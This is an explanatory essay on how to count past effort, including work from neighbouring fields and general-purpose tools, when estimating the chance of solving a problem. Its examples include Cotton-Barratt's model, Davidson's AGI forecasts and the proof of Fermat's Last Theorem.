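# Counting work from other fields and general-purpose tools towards the effort spent on a problem

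## Why does it matter how much effort a problem has already absorbed?

Researchers and funders often have to choose between problems without knowing how hard any of them is. Nobody can tell in advance how much work it will take to build an economical fusion reactor, or to settle the Goldbach conjecture (that every even number above two is the sum of two primes). But the work people have already done on a problem without solving it nearly always provides some evidence of its difficulty. A problem that is still unsolved after researchers have spent a combined ten thousand years on it is probably harder than one that is still unsolved after ten.

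A problem's effort count is the total effort that someone counts as spent on it so far. People usually state it in money or in researcher-years (one researcher-year is one person's full-time work for a year). The count matters because people use it to estimate what the next year of work, or the next million dollars, is likely to achieve.

### A threshold of unknown size

Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research group at the University of Oxford, worked out a simple version of this reasoning in a series of posts and a 2014 lecture, *Prioritising under uncertainty*. His model covers one-off problems, which need to be solved only once and don't belong to a class of tasks that take a familiar amount of effort. It applies to proving a theorem but not to proofreading a book, where the first few pages show roughly how much effort the rest will take. Splitting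 the theorem into smaller steps doesn't improve the estimate much, since a single step may account for nearly all the difficulty.

In the model, each problem has a difficulty, D, and stays wholly unsolved until total effort reaches D, when it is solved. This is crude, since researchers differ in ability and some get lucky, but it puts all the uncertainty into one number. Cotton-Barratt is concerned with problems for which people do not know even the order of magnitude of D. As a rough test, a problem qualifies if there is no amount X for which one would put more than 30% probability on D lying between X and 10X.

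How should someone this ignorant spread their belief over possible values of D? One answer is that their beliefs should look the same whether they measure effort in hours or in decades, since they have no idea of the scale. Power laws have this property. Starting from a power law and ruling out every value of D below the effort z that has already failed leaves a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that the problem is still unsolved at a larger total z′ is

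(z / z′)^α

The shape parameter α sets how thick the tail is. The chance of a solution by the time total effort has doubled is 50% with α = 1 and about 10% with α = 0.15.

Cotton-Barratt credits this proposal to Fallenstein and Mennen (2013), who applied it in *Predicting AGI* to the wait until researchers can see a clear path to artificial general intelligence. Of their three justifications for the distribution, the easiest to follow is its link to Laplace's rule of succession, an eighteenth-century rule for estimating an unknown chance from past successes and failures. Suppose every unit of effort has the same unknown chance of success. Each failure is evidence that this chance is small, so the estimate falls roughly as α/z. After ten times as much failed work, the estimated chance that the next unit succeeds is about a tenth of what it was.

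Cotton-Barratt sees no way to derive α from first principles and suggests estimating it from a broad class of solved problems. The alternative is a prior (a starting belief) that needs more familiar inputs: x, the least effort at which a solution was ever plausible, and y, the largest plausible difficulty. This prior, called log-uniform, gives every doubling between x and y the same probability. The lecture notes *Ignorance pdfs* present it as the way to express complete ignorance of a scale within an allowed range. The limits are necessary because equal probabilities for endless doublings would add up to more than one. x and y must be at least three and a third orders of magnitude apart to pass the 30% test.

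The word "ignorance" is slightly misleading here. The philosopher of science John D. Norton doubts that any prior can represent ignorance, because probabilities over all the possibilities must add up to one, which leaves no value free to stand for having no opinion. For example, a log-uniform prior between 1 and 1,000,000 researcher-years gives a one-in-six chance that the problem needs fewer than ten. That is a definite opinion, and a specialist might reject it at once.

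### From failed effort to a chance of success

Before any work starts, the log-uniform prior gives the chance of success by total effort z as

ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Now suppose that z has gone in and the problem is still open. Every value of D below z drops out. The probability that remains, between z and y, is ln(y/z) / ln(y/x), and the part of it lying between z and a larger total z′ is ln(z′/z) / ln(y/x). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that a problem unsolved after z falls by z′:

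ln(z′/z) / ln(y/z)

The lower limit x has cancelled, so it no longer matters how easy the problem might once have been. Because only ratios are left, money and researcher-years give the same answer as long as one converts into the other at a fixed rate.

If a problem has absorbed 1,000 researcher-years and could plausibly need up to 1,000,000, the chance that another 1,000 will solve it is ln 2 / ln 1,000, or 10%. The chance reaches 50% only when the total reaches about 31,600 researcher-years. The next single researcher-year has about one chance in 6,900 of solving the problem, from the formula 1 / (z × ln(y/z)), where z is the effort so far and y is the maximum. If the second thousand fails too, the next doubling, from 2,000 to 4,000, has an 11% chance, slightly higher because the total is closer to the maximum. But that doubling requires twice as much work, and the next single researcher-year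 has only about one chance in 12,400.

The ceiling y is a guess, but errors in it have little effect. In the example, raising it tenfold changes the 10% to 7.5%, and lowering it tenfold changes the 10% to 15%. Cotton-Barratt makes the general point in a follow-up, *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), that a logarithm shrinks errors about how much more work a problem might need. Errors in the effort count z matter more because, in the formula for the chance per researcher-year, z also appears outside the logarithm, so they pass through to the result almost in full.

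The same follow-up uses the probability to guide spending. If a solution is worth B for each year it arrives earlier, the benefit of one more unit of work is about kB/z, where k is tractability. Cotton-Barratt notes that this closely matches an informal rule that the charity evaluator GiveWell and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours already used, which rates causes by scale (B), neglectedness (1/z) and tractability (k). A related formula, for a field whose funding grows steadily, replaces z with current annual spending. For nuclear fusion, Cotton-Barratt assumes $5 billion of annual spending, $1,000 billion of annual benefit and an even chance of success by the time spending has grown a hundredfold. This gives about $22 of benefit for each extra dollar. Counting other physics research that helps fusion might raise the spending figure to $10 billion, which would roughly halve the benefit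 per dollar.

Historical data offer only a weak check on this. In *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, Hisano and Sornette (2012) dated 144 conjectures from a Wikipedia list, of which mathematicians had settled 60 by January 2012. A constant chance of being settled of about 1% a year fitted the waiting times, but three other families of distribution fitted nearly as well, and the list probably leaves out many conjectures that were settled quickly. Hisano and Sornette also measured time in calendar years, although the number of mathematicians was growing. They used world population, which grew by nearly 2% a year, as a rough proxy for that number. The Pareto version predicts a constant yearly chance when cumulative effort grows by a steady percentage, so the result is compatible with the model but does not distinguish it from its rivals.

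Their own forecast illustrates why the calculation has to account for past failure. They gave a 41% chance that the P versus NP problem (roughly, whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check) would be answered by 2024, and it was not. The 41% matches what a 1% yearly chance gives over the whole 53 years from 1971, when Stephen Cook posed the problem. But about 41 of those years had already passed without a proof by 2012, and the same rate gives only about 11% for the remaining twelve.

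### Where the model fails

Sometimes people know the minimum or maximum effort a problem will need, and Cotton-Barratt gives an example of each. If a project contains a routine part that will certainly take 1,000 units of work, plus a part of unknown difficulty, then D cannot be below 1,000 and may well lie just above it. A doubling of effort that ends below 1,000 has no chance of solving the problem. If a slow method is sure to work but takes, say, 100,000 units, the only uncertainty is whether someone will find a shortcut, and the distribution has a spike at 100,000 where the smooth version would have a tail.

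Some problems may have no solution. The simplest way to account for this is to multiply the chance of success by the probability that a solution exists, but that probability should itself fall as work goes on without result. Suppose someone is initially 80% confident that a problem is soluble and sets the limits at 1 and 1,000,000 researcher-years. The first 1,000 researcher-years cover half of the logarithmic range. If they produce no solution, the confidence falls to 67%, and the chance of success in the next doubling of effort is 6.7% rather than 10%. The lower limit does matter here, because it determines how surprising the failure was.

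Researchers usually also have some idea of how far they have come. Taken literally, the formula implies that an extra $100 spent on fusion today has a small chance of solving the problem today, but everyone in the field knows that it has none. Cotton-Barratt replies that the decision depends on how much sooner extra money brings the eventual solution, and that a short period of certain failure hardly changes this. The reply works for short periods, but it does not justify a forecast about the next few years when specialists can name several obstacles that nobody has begun to clear.

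*Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) points to a different limitation of counting total effort. In its model, a solver divides effort among approaches, each either valid or flawed, to a problem that is either easy or hard. Failure may mean that the approach is flawed or that the problem is hard, and the best policy switches between trying new approaches and returning to abandoned ones. The solver therefore has to remember the effort spent on each approach, not just the total. If a thousand researcher-years went into one approach without success, that mostly shows that the approach was flawed, because a valid one would have succeeded by then even on a hard problem (provided that hard problems can be solved at all). If the same effort failed across fifty approaches, it would be much stronger evidence that the problem is hard.

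### Which effort belongs in the count

Cotton-Barratt's D is an amount of "resources". The model works with any consistent way of adding them up, but it does not specify which resources to include. The target problem is the problem whose difficulty is in question. Direct effort is work that people do to solve it, and adjacent effort is work that they do for other reasons but that still helps. Some of this help comes through general-purpose tools, which are methods, instruments or machines useful for many problems, such as the computer or deep learning (training many-layered neural networks on data).

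For some famous problems, it is far from obvious how much earlier work to count towards the effort spent on them. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2, draws on algebraic geometry that mathematicians had developed largely for other purposes. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts a protein's shape from its chain of amino acids, depends on deep learning and on decades of laboratory work that determined protein structures one by one.

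Part of the difficulty is that z in the formula measures both how much of the necessary work is done and how much searching has failed. Direct effort increases both, but adjacent effort can increase the first without the second. A geometer who builds a theory for its own sake may supply half of what a later proof needs without ever having tried to prove the theorem, and the lack of a proof at the end of that career is poor evidence that the theorem is hard. Cotton-Barratt's rule for updating on failure assumes that the people doing the work would have recognised a solution if they had reached one, which may not be true of people who are not looking for it.

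The start date of a count raises the same issue. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Tom Davidson forecasts artificial general intelligence, meaning programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, from the fact that nobody had built it by the end of 2020. In one version, each calendar year is a trial, and the first trial has a 1% chance of success. Counting failures from 1956, when AI became a field, gives an 8.9% chance of success by 2036. Counting from 1650, when philosophers began trying to represent rational thought as a system of symbols, gives 3.3%, and counting from 5000 BC, on the theory that people have always tried to automate their work, gives 0.22%. Davidson considers the last figure misleading because there was far less technical progress in an ancient year than in a modern one. Weighting the early years by population, economic growth or technological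 progress raises it to between 4% and 5%.

It is common to count only direct effort. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, by 80,000 Hours, usually does so because what it calls "indirect effort" is hard to measure and even harder to adjust for usefulness. Its example is ageing. Few groups work directly on the causes of ageing, while biomedical research as a whole is vastly larger and probably accounts for most of the progress. An estimate that leaves out this research can still be sound if the measure of solvability takes the research into account, because doubling a small direct effort will not solve the problem much faster when most of the useful work happens elsewhere. z, z′ and y must all follow the same inclusion rule, the stated rule for which work enters the count. If z includes only direct effort, y should not be set using solved problems whose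 totals include everything.

The rule matters much more for some problems than for others. The 2026 essay *How hard a problem is alignment* gives rough totals, estimated by AI models, for several large undertakings. The total for P versus NP is about 3,000 to 6,000 person-years, depending mostly on what fraction of neighbouring work in complexity theory is credited to it. The total for the Apollo programme is between 3.3 and 3.7 million person-years. Only about 3% of that is earlier rocketry, including the German V-2 and the American missile programmes, so leaving it out would hardly change the total.

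## How does counting work from other fields change the odds of a solution?

Counting work from other fields can easily make the estimate of total effort a hundred times larger, but this alone doesn't change the odds of a solution. If a problem is still open at total effort z, the chance that it is solved by the time effort reaches z′ is ln(z′/z) / ln(y/z), where y is the largest plausible difficulty. The formula depends only on ratios, so multiplying z, z′ and y by the same number doesn't change the result.

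In the earlier example, 1,000 researcher-years of direct effort had been spent, the ceiling was 1,000,000 and another 1,000 researcher-years were to come, which gave a 10.0% chance of a solution. If every year of direct work has always come with 100 years of useful work in other fields, and always will, counting all of it gives 101,000 researcher-years so far, 202,000 after the doubling and a ceiling of 101,000,000. The chance is still 10.0%, because all three figures are multiplied by 101.

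Counting adjacent effort lowers the average chance of a solution per researcher-year from about one in 10,000 to about one in a million, but it also multiplies the number of future researcher-years by 101, which offsets the drop. The ranking of problems on a funder's list would also stay the same if adjacent effort were 100 times direct effort for every problem and grew in step with it.

Adjacent effort can change the odds only if it grows faster or slower than direct effort, or if someone adds it to z and z′ without also counting it in y by the same rule.

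### A problem with a large neighbouring field

Suppose direct effort again doubles from 1,000 to 2,000 researcher-years, but adjacent effort grows only from 100,000 to 120,000. The table compares three inclusion rules. The middle rule gives adjacent work a relevance weight of 0.02, so fifty researcher-years of it count as one researcher-year of direct work.

| Inclusion rule | Count now | Count later | Growth | Chance if y is 1,000 times the current count | Chance if y stays at 1,000,000 |
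|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effort only | 1,000 | 2,000 | 100% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Adjacent effort at a weight of 0.02 | 3,000 | 4,400 | 47% | 5.5% | 6.6% |
| Everything in full | 101,000 | 122,000 | 21% | 2.7% | 8.2% |

In the fifth column the ceiling moves with the count, so all the differences come from growth. Direct effort grows by 100% and the other effort by 20%, and the total grows by the average of these rates, weighted by each kind of effort's share of the count. Direct effort makes up about 1% of the full count, so its doubling adds little to the total's growth. When the other effort is given a weight of 0.02, direct effort makes up a third of the count, and the total grows by 47%.

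A relevance weight works only by changing these shares, so its effect is very uneven. The chance is 10.0% at a weight of zero, 6.8% at 0.01, 5.5% at 0.02, 3.5% at 0.1 and 2.7% at 1. When the neighbouring field is a hundred times larger than the direct effort, people who disagree about whether its work deserves 2% credit or none will therefore differ much more in their forecasts than people who disagree about whether it deserves 10% or full credit.

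Including more work can raise the odds as well as lower them. If adjacent effort tripled while direct effort doubled, the full count would give a 15.9% chance of a solution, compared with 10.0% from direct effort alone. A forecaster who left out the fast-growing adjacent field would then be too pessimistic.

The last column shows the chance of a solution if the ceiling stays at 1,000,000 researcher-years. That ceiling is a thousand times the direct effort but less than ten times the full count, so using the full count removes about two thirds of the remaining range on a logarithmic scale, and the chance triples from 2.7% to 8.2%. With a weight of 0.02, the ceiling is still 333 times the count, so the chance rises only from 5.5% to 6.6%. These higher figures are correct only if the million was chosen as a limit on the total effort needed, counted by the same rule, rather than on direct effort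 alone.

### Solved problems have to follow the same rule

People often set the ceiling, or judge how hard a problem is, by looking at solved problems. This makes it easy to mix two rules for counting effort without noticing. Historians of a solved problem tend to trace everything that went into the solution, while a funder looking at an open problem may count only the people who say they work on it.

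Suppose a similar problem was solved after 1,000 researcher-years of direct work and 100,000 of adjacent work, and the recorded total is 101,000. The open problem has received the same amounts of both, but the funder finds only the 1,000 years of direct work and concludes that it has had about 1% of the effort the solved one needed. The open problem therefore looks neglected, although it remains unsolved after as much work as the solved one took.

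The formula also gives a wrong answer when the two counting rules are mixed. If the ceiling comes from broad histories, at 101,000,000, and the effort so far comes from a narrow count, at 1,000, then the next doubling of direct effort has a 6.0% chance of success. Counting narrowly throughout gives 10.0%, and counting broadly throughout gives 2.7%. The opposite mixture can fail completely, because a broad count of 101,000 exceeds a narrow ceiling of 100,000, as if the problem had already received more work than it could ever need.

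The rule "count the adjacent work that helped" requires hindsight. People can apply it to a solved problem by inspecting what went into the solution, but nobody knows yet which neighbouring results will matter for an open problem. A rule such as "count all work in these three fields at 5%" is cruder, but people can apply it to both kinds of problem.

The problem needs to be defined with the same care. 80,000 Hours warns that a carefully chosen narrow problem tends to score better than a broad one. For example, fighting malaria looks more pressing than improving global health as a whole because it is an especially promising part of that work. Someone who measures the benefits of solving the broad problem but only the effort spent on the narrow one will get a score that is too high for either.

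### When one kind of work can't replace the other

Adding weighted adjacent effort to direct effort assumes that one can substitute for the other. If fifty adjacent researcher-years are always worth one direct researcher-year, then enough adjacent work will solve the problem without anybody trying to solve it. This may be reasonable when the neighbouring field is working on nearly the same question, but it is much less reasonable when the field supplies theories or instruments that somebody still has to apply to the problem.

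One way to represent the need for both direct and adjacent effort is to use the square root of their product as the combined input. In the example, this input rises from 10,000 to about 15,500. If the ceiling is again a thousand times the current value, the chance of a solution is 6.3%, with 5.0 percentage points coming from the doubling of direct effort and 1.3 from the growth of adjacent effort.

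The multiplied version no longer needs a relevance weight. Counting every adjacent researcher-year as a fiftieth of what it counted for previously multiplies the input by the same constant before and after, so the constant cancels. The result depends instead on how strongly the input responds to each kind of effort. The square root gives them equal influence. The chance would be 9.3% if direct effort had nine tenths of the influence, and 3.4% if adjacent effort did. These shares are as hard to estimate as a relevance weight, but they measure the effect of a percentage increase in either kind of effort, whereas a relevance weight gives the number of adjacent years that can replace a direct year.

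In the extreme case, the two kinds of work are useful only in a fixed proportion, so progress is limited by whichever is in short supply. If each year of direct work can use at most ten years of adjacent work, there is already ten times as much adjacent work as can be used. More of it adds nothing, and doubling direct effort gives the full 10.0% chance of a solution. If each year of direct work instead needs a thousand years of adjacent work, adjacent work is in short supply. The chance is then 2.6%, all of it from the neighbouring field's 20% growth, and the extra 1,000 researcher-years of direct work add nothing.

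These assumptions matter even more to a funder than to a forecaster. Cotton-Barratt points out that the value of extra work is the difference between what would happen with it and without it. Suppose direct work stopped but adjacent effort still grew to 120,000 researcher-years. Under the full count, the chance would drop only from 2.7% to 2.6%, so the 1,000 extra researcher-years of direct effort would contribute about a tenth of a percentage point. They would contribute 3.7 points with a weight of 0.02, and 5.0 with the square root. Across the three assumptions, the forecasts vary by a factor of a little over two, from 2.7% to 6.3%, but the value of the direct work varies by a factor of about forty.

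### Counting direct effort only and adjusting solvability

80,000 Hours usually counts only direct effort, which avoids the need for a relevance weight. Its framework multiplies three quantities to find how much good one extra person or dollar does. Scale is the good that solving the whole problem would do. Neglectedness is the percentage by which one extra person or dollar would increase the effort. Solvability is the share of the remaining problem that doubling direct effort would probably solve, and it is the score that should fall when most of the useful work happens elsewhere.

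*Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* notes that multiplying the three terms works whatever the relation between spending and progress, because the intermediate terms cancel. But people may still fill in the terms inconsistently. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* describes how solvability changed from a qualitative score to a percentage, so the rule can now be checked with numbers.

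According to 80,000 Hours, a weighted count of effort should give roughly the same answer as a direct count, as long as both neglectedness and solvability are based on the weighted count. We can test this in the example by keeping adjacent effort at 100,000 researcher-years with a weight of 0.02. We also treat a 10% chance of a complete solution as equivalent to solving 10% of the problem, as the framework does.

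- **Direct count.** Doubling direct effort raises the weighted total from 3,000 to 4,000. That has a 4.2% chance of solving the problem, or about one in 24,000 for each of the 1,000 extra researcher-years.
- **Weighted count.** Doubling the whole total, from 3,000 to 6,000, has a 10.0% chance, or about one in 29,900 for each of the 3,000 extra units.

The two answers differ by about a quarter. They differ only because the framework defines solvability by a doubling of effort, and doubling the larger total runs further into diminishing returns. For a single extra researcher-year, both methods give a one in 20,700 chance of a solution. The gap can't exceed 44% however large the neighbouring field is, or about a third of a point on a scoring scale where two points represent a factor of ten. So the claim that the two methods are roughly equivalent is correct, at least when the two kinds of effort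 are substitutes.

This depends on the assessor lowering the solvability score from 10.0% to 4.2%. An assessor who leaves it at 10%, perhaps because similar problems received that score, will overrate direct work by a factor of 2.4. If adjacent work deserved full weight, the right score would be 0.14%, and leaving it at 10% would overrate direct work about seventyfold. To make the adjustment, the assessor needs to know how much of the useful work happens elsewhere, which is the information a relevance weight would have supplied. 80,000 Hours describes solvability as typically the hardest of the three factors to score.

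The direct count has an advantage when there is evidence of what extra direct effort has achieved, as there is for some health problems but not for an unproved theorem. Past programmes against HIV, malaria and tuberculosis give some idea of how many lives additional health spending saves. Those results already reflect any help the programmes received from other research, so nobody has to estimate it separately.

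80,000 Hours lowers the score because other groups will already have tried many of the promising approaches, but this reasoning assumes that their work substitutes for direct work. If the neighbouring field mainly produces tools that direct researchers then apply, its size is no reason to expect less from those researchers. Under the square-root assumption, doubling direct effort has a 5.0% chance of success whether adjacent effort is 100,000 researcher-years or ten million. If direct researchers are the bottleneck, the chance is the full 10.0%. A large amount of biomedical research could therefore make specialised work on ageing less or more valuable, depending on whether biomedical researchers are already doing that work or producing results that too few people apply to ageing.

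### Start dates and trials in Davidson's forecast

Davidson's 2021 framework for forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI) doesn't weight effort by field, but it faces the same choices in another form. It treats the history of AI as a series of failed trials and has four inputs. Two of them, the start date and the definition of a trial, determine which past effort counts. The third is the chance of success on the first trial, 1/N. The fourth, which Davidson calls the number of virtual successes, controls how quickly failure lowers that estimate, and its usual value is one. After n failures the next trial then has a chance of 1/(N + n), and the chance of at least one success in the next m trials is

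m / (N + n + m − 1)

With 64 failed yearly trials from 1956 to 2020, 16 more trials by 2036, and N set to 100, this gives 16/179, the source of the earlier 8.9% figure.

Like the ceiling y, N has to change whenever the unit of effort changes. Laplace's rule of succession fixes N at 2 for any kind of trial. Applied to the first ten years of AI research, it gives a 91% chance of success if each year is a trial and 99% if each month is. Davidson instead chooses N so that the chance of success over a fixed period stays the same, say 10% in the first twenty years. Switching from years to months then makes N, n and m all about twelve times larger, and the forecast hardly changes.

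Moving the start date back increases n but doesn't change N or m. A start in 5000 BC gives about 7,000 failed yearly trials, which outweigh everything else, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 0.2% whether the first trial had one chance in 50 or one in 1,000. With a start in 1956, those two assumptions give 12% and 1.5%. As Epoch AI explains in *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), with the 5000 BC start the model gives an ancient year the same odds as a modern one, so it counts extremely remote adjacent effort at full weight.

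Davidson's correction for the early years works like a relevance weight. It counts the period from 5000 BC to 1956 as 139 modern trials if the measure is technological progress, 168 if it is population and 220 if it is economic growth, so the average year in that period gets a weight of between 0.02 and 0.03. The chance of success by 2036 is then between about 1% and 7%, again depending on how likely success seemed at the outset.

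Lowering the first-trial chance of success can give exactly the same forecast as moving the start date. Davidson notes that adding 139 early failures to a first-trial chance of 1/100 is equivalent to starting in 1956 with a first-trial chance of 1/239. This resembles the solvability adjustment, since the older work lowers the estimated chance that each trial succeeds instead of being counted as failed trials. As with solvability, the two methods agree only if one actually lowers that estimate.

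The definition of a trial affects the odds mainly through the growth rate of the effort it counts. In one version, a trial is a 1% increase in the total number of researcher-years spent on AI. Davidson sets the first-trial chance so that this version agrees with the calendar version if the total grows by 4.3% a year, the average growth in the effective number of researchers in American research and development between 1930 and 2014. AI was growing faster, with the number of peer-reviewed AI papers rising by about 11% a year over two decades. Using that rate raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 7.9%, with N at 300 for yearly trials. The absolute size of the field doesn't enter the calculation. Counting all American research and development as work towards AGI would make the total much larger, but the chance would return to 4.2% because that total would grow at 4.3% a year.

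Even this version has to count some earlier work, because a total of zero can't rise by 1%. Davidson assumes that the field was already growing steadily by 1956, which implies that some researcher-years had accumulated before its official beginning. At 11% growth, that earlier work equals about nine years of work at the 1956 rate. Counting more mathematicians and engineers as contributors by then would make the starting total larger, so the first decades would contain fewer trials.

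A third version defines a trial as a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation used to develop an AI system. Its central estimate is 15%, partly because it gives half the weight to a much later start date. The reasoning for the later start is that no attempt could have succeeded before developers had enough computation to run something like a human brain for two weeks, so earlier failures are not evidence of difficulty. A variant with this late start gives about 17%, while one that starts in 1956 gives 12%, even though the first trial is more likely to succeed in the 1956 variant.

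Davidson estimates how many doublings of computation are worth one doubling of researcher-years. An OpenAI analysis had found that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given performance in image recognition by a factor of 44, or about 5.5 doublings, in seven years, while total researcher-years roughly doubled. This suggests an exchange rate of about 5.5. If spending on the largest system reaches $100 million by 2036, the chance of AGI by then is 13% at a rate of 1, 7.0% at 5 and 4.4% at 10. A fixed exchange rate between doublings implies that the two inputs multiply, as in the square-root example. Davidson acknowledges that if researchers and computation replace each other more or less easily than this assumes, the rate depends on how much of each there already is.

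Each version still counts only one kind of input as a trial, and Davidson combines them by giving each a weight. The versions imply different chances of success over time, so the failure so far is also evidence about which version to trust. One comparison starts with equal weight on yearly trials and on a version in which each doubling of computation counts as much as a doubling of research. Under the second version, it was much less likely that nobody would have built AGI by 2020, so its weight falls from 50% to 23%, and the combined chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 13% to 8.3%.

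## How much of the mathematics behind Fermat's Last Theorem was aimed at it?

Most of the mathematics in the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem came from people working on something else, and most of the work on the theorem itself did not lead to the proof. Reasonable counts of the effort behind the proof therefore differ by a factor of several thousand.

In the 1630s, Pierre de Fermat wrote in the margin of a book that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. He proved the case n = 4, and other mathematicians had proved 3, 5 and 7 by the middle of the nineteenth century. Only 4 and the odd primes need a proof, because a solution for n = 15, say, would also give one for n = 3 (a¹⁵ is the cube of a⁵). Andrew Wiles published the first complete proof in 1995, in *Modular elliptic curves and Fermat's Last Theorem* and a shorter paper with Richard Taylor.

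### How the proof works

The argument assumes that a solution exists for some prime exponent p and derives a contradiction. Suppose that aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ. In 1982 the German mathematician Gerhard Frey used such a solution to write down the curve

y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ)

This is an elliptic curve, which roughly means that y² equals a cubic in x with no repeated roots. The roots of the cubic are 0, aᵖ and −bᵖ. The philosopher of mathematics Colin McLarty explains in *Fermat's Last Theorem* (2024) that the curve is unusual because the gaps between these roots are aᵖ, bᵖ and cᵖ, which are all exact pth powers. Frey suspected that a curve like this could not be modular.

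Modularity links elliptic curves to modular forms. Both concepts date from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, according to an Abel Prize (2021) account of Wiles's work. Each elliptic curve has a list of numbers, one for each prime ℓ. The number for ℓ is the difference between ℓ and the count of solutions to the curve's equation when only remainders after division by ℓ are used. A modular form is a function on half of the complex plane with unusually many symmetries, and its list consists of the coefficients of its expansion as an infinite series. A curve is modular if some modular form has the same list, apart from a few exceptional primes. The Taniyama–Shimura conjecture says that every elliptic curve with rational coefficients is modular.

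Jean-Pierre Serre worked out what was missing from Frey's suggestion, and Kenneth Ribet then proved it. Each modular form has a level, a whole number that measures how complicated its symmetries are. Ribet showed that if Frey's curve matched a modular form of any level, then a form of level 2 would also match it, up to multiples of p. There are no forms of the right kind at level 2, so Frey's curve can't be modular. This argument also needs a theorem that Barry Mazur proved in the 1970s. Proving the Taniyama–Shimura conjecture for "semistable" curves, a class that includes Frey's, would therefore be enough to prove Fermat's theorem.

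Wiles supplied that proof. Elliptic curves have a rule for adding points, and nine points on each curve give zero when tripled. The symmetries of the algebraic numbers rearrange these nine points, and these rearrangements can be written as a set of small matrices called a Galois representation. A theorem of Robert Langlands and Jerrold Tunnell shows that these matrices come from a modular form, so the curve and the form match up to multiples of 3. Mazur's deformation theory describes every way of refining such a match to multiples of 9, 27 and so on. Wiles compared R, which captures all the refinements that a semistable curve could have, with T, which captures only those that come from modular forms. With Taylor's help, he proved that R = T, which showed that the curve itself is modular. The prime 3 doesn't work as a starting point for every curve, but Wiles found a way to switch to 5, and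 at least one of the two works for every semistable curve.

### What the contributors were trying to do

We can answer part of the question from publication dates. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, an account of a recent computer check of the proof, lists the sources of its main steps. Excluding software and a later exposition, there are eleven, published between 1954 and 1995. Six had appeared by 1981, before Frey's first paper on these curves, so their authors could not have been following this route to Fermat's theorem, though they might have hoped to help with it in some other way.

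Yutaka Taniyama raised the idea behind the conjecture in the 1950s. Goro Shimura formulated it in the early 1960s, according to a review of Wiles's paper in the course notes *Math 252*. The conjecture concerns elliptic curves in general, and McLarty points out that number theorists knew for years how useful it would be if true. Fermat's theorem, by contrast, is easy to state but has few consequences.

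In a 1967 letter to André Weil, Langlands set out a huge programme for unifying parts of number theory and analysis. The 1980 book that the proof uses is part of that programme. Tunnell's 1981 paper, *Artin's conjecture for representations of octahedral type*, concerns a much older problem about functions attached to Galois representations. A short account on Tunnell's website, Rutgers' *Fermat's Last Theorem*, ranks the progress on elliptic curves above the proof of Fermat's theorem.

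McLarty writes that in the two papers on the list, Mazur "was not aiming at FLT per se" and wanted to bring geometry into arithmetic in general. The deformation theory came later, in the second half of the 1980s, so its date doesn't rule out an interest in Fermat. But it grew out of Haruzo Hida's work on families of modular forms, which was done for other reasons.

The aims of the people who made the connection are harder to classify. Yves Hellegouarch and Vadim Demyanenko had independently linked Fermat's equation to elliptic curves by 1971, but they were asking which points such curves can have. Frey proposed a strategy for Fermat's theorem, though the title of his 1986 paper, *Links between stable elliptic curves and certain Diophantine equations*, is broader. Serre's conjecture covered a class of Galois representations, with Fermat's theorem as one consequence, and Ribet proved the part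 of the conjecture needed for Fermat's theorem. The number theorist Henri Darmon lists both Frey's approach and Serre's conjecture among the discoveries that Fermat's theorem motivated. It seems fair to count some, but not all, of this work as direct effort.

Only Wiles's aim is quite clear, and even that changed over time. In an autobiographical note for the Shaw Prize, he recalls spending many hours on the theorem as a child and putting it aside when he started graduate work. He then spent more than a decade researching elliptic curves and modular curves, first with John Coates and then with Mazur. When he heard of Ribet's result in 1986, the theories he had been studying turned out to be exactly those the new approach needed. He worked on the theorem from then on, and states in the National Academy of Sciences' *Andrew J. Wiles* that the quest to prove it motivated the work. His research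 was therefore adjacent effort until 1986 and direct effort afterwards, although its subject hardly changed.

Wiles also kept the project private for seven years, so a 1990 survey of number theorists working on Fermat's theorem would probably have missed him. Even the title of the 1993 lectures that announced the result, "Modular forms, elliptic curves, and Galois representations", did not mention Fermat (Rubin and Silverberg, 1994, *A Report on Wiles' Cambridge Lectures*).

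### Kummer, and what attempts on the theorem gave to other mathematics

The case of the nineteenth-century German mathematician Ernst Kummer shows that aims can remain uncertain even after historians have studied them closely. The usual story is that Kummer invented ideal numbers to rescue a failed proof of Fermat's theorem. In 1847 Gabriel Lamé announced a proof of the whole theorem. It used complex numbers built from a pth root of 1 to split aᵖ + bᵖ into p factors, then assumed that these numbers break down into primes in only one way, as ordinary whole numbers do. Joseph Liouville quickly pointed out the gap, and a letter from Kummer showed that the assumption fails for p = 23. Kummer's ideal numbers restore a form of unique factorisation, and he used them to prove the theorem for a large class of exponents, now called the regular primes.

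Historians, notably Harold Edwards, put more weight on Kummer's interest in reciprocity laws. The simplest of these connects two questions about a pair of odd primes p and q: whether p differs from some square by a multiple of q, and whether q differs from some square by a multiple of p. Kummer wanted similar laws for higher powers, which also required factorising the new numbers. He had found by 1844, three years before Lamé's announcement, that unique factorisation can fail, so Lamé's mistake can't have started his work.

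McLarty takes a middle position, that Fermat's theorem was one reason for studying factorisation but not the first. In his list, Darmon credits Fermat's theorem with Kummer's theory of ideals. One could count Kummer's years as direct effort, adjacent effort or a mix, and the choice makes little difference to the total because he was only one person. It matters more for later mathematicians, because algebraic number theory grew partly out of ideal numbers. If Kummer was working on Fermat's theorem, one might argue that some of them were too.

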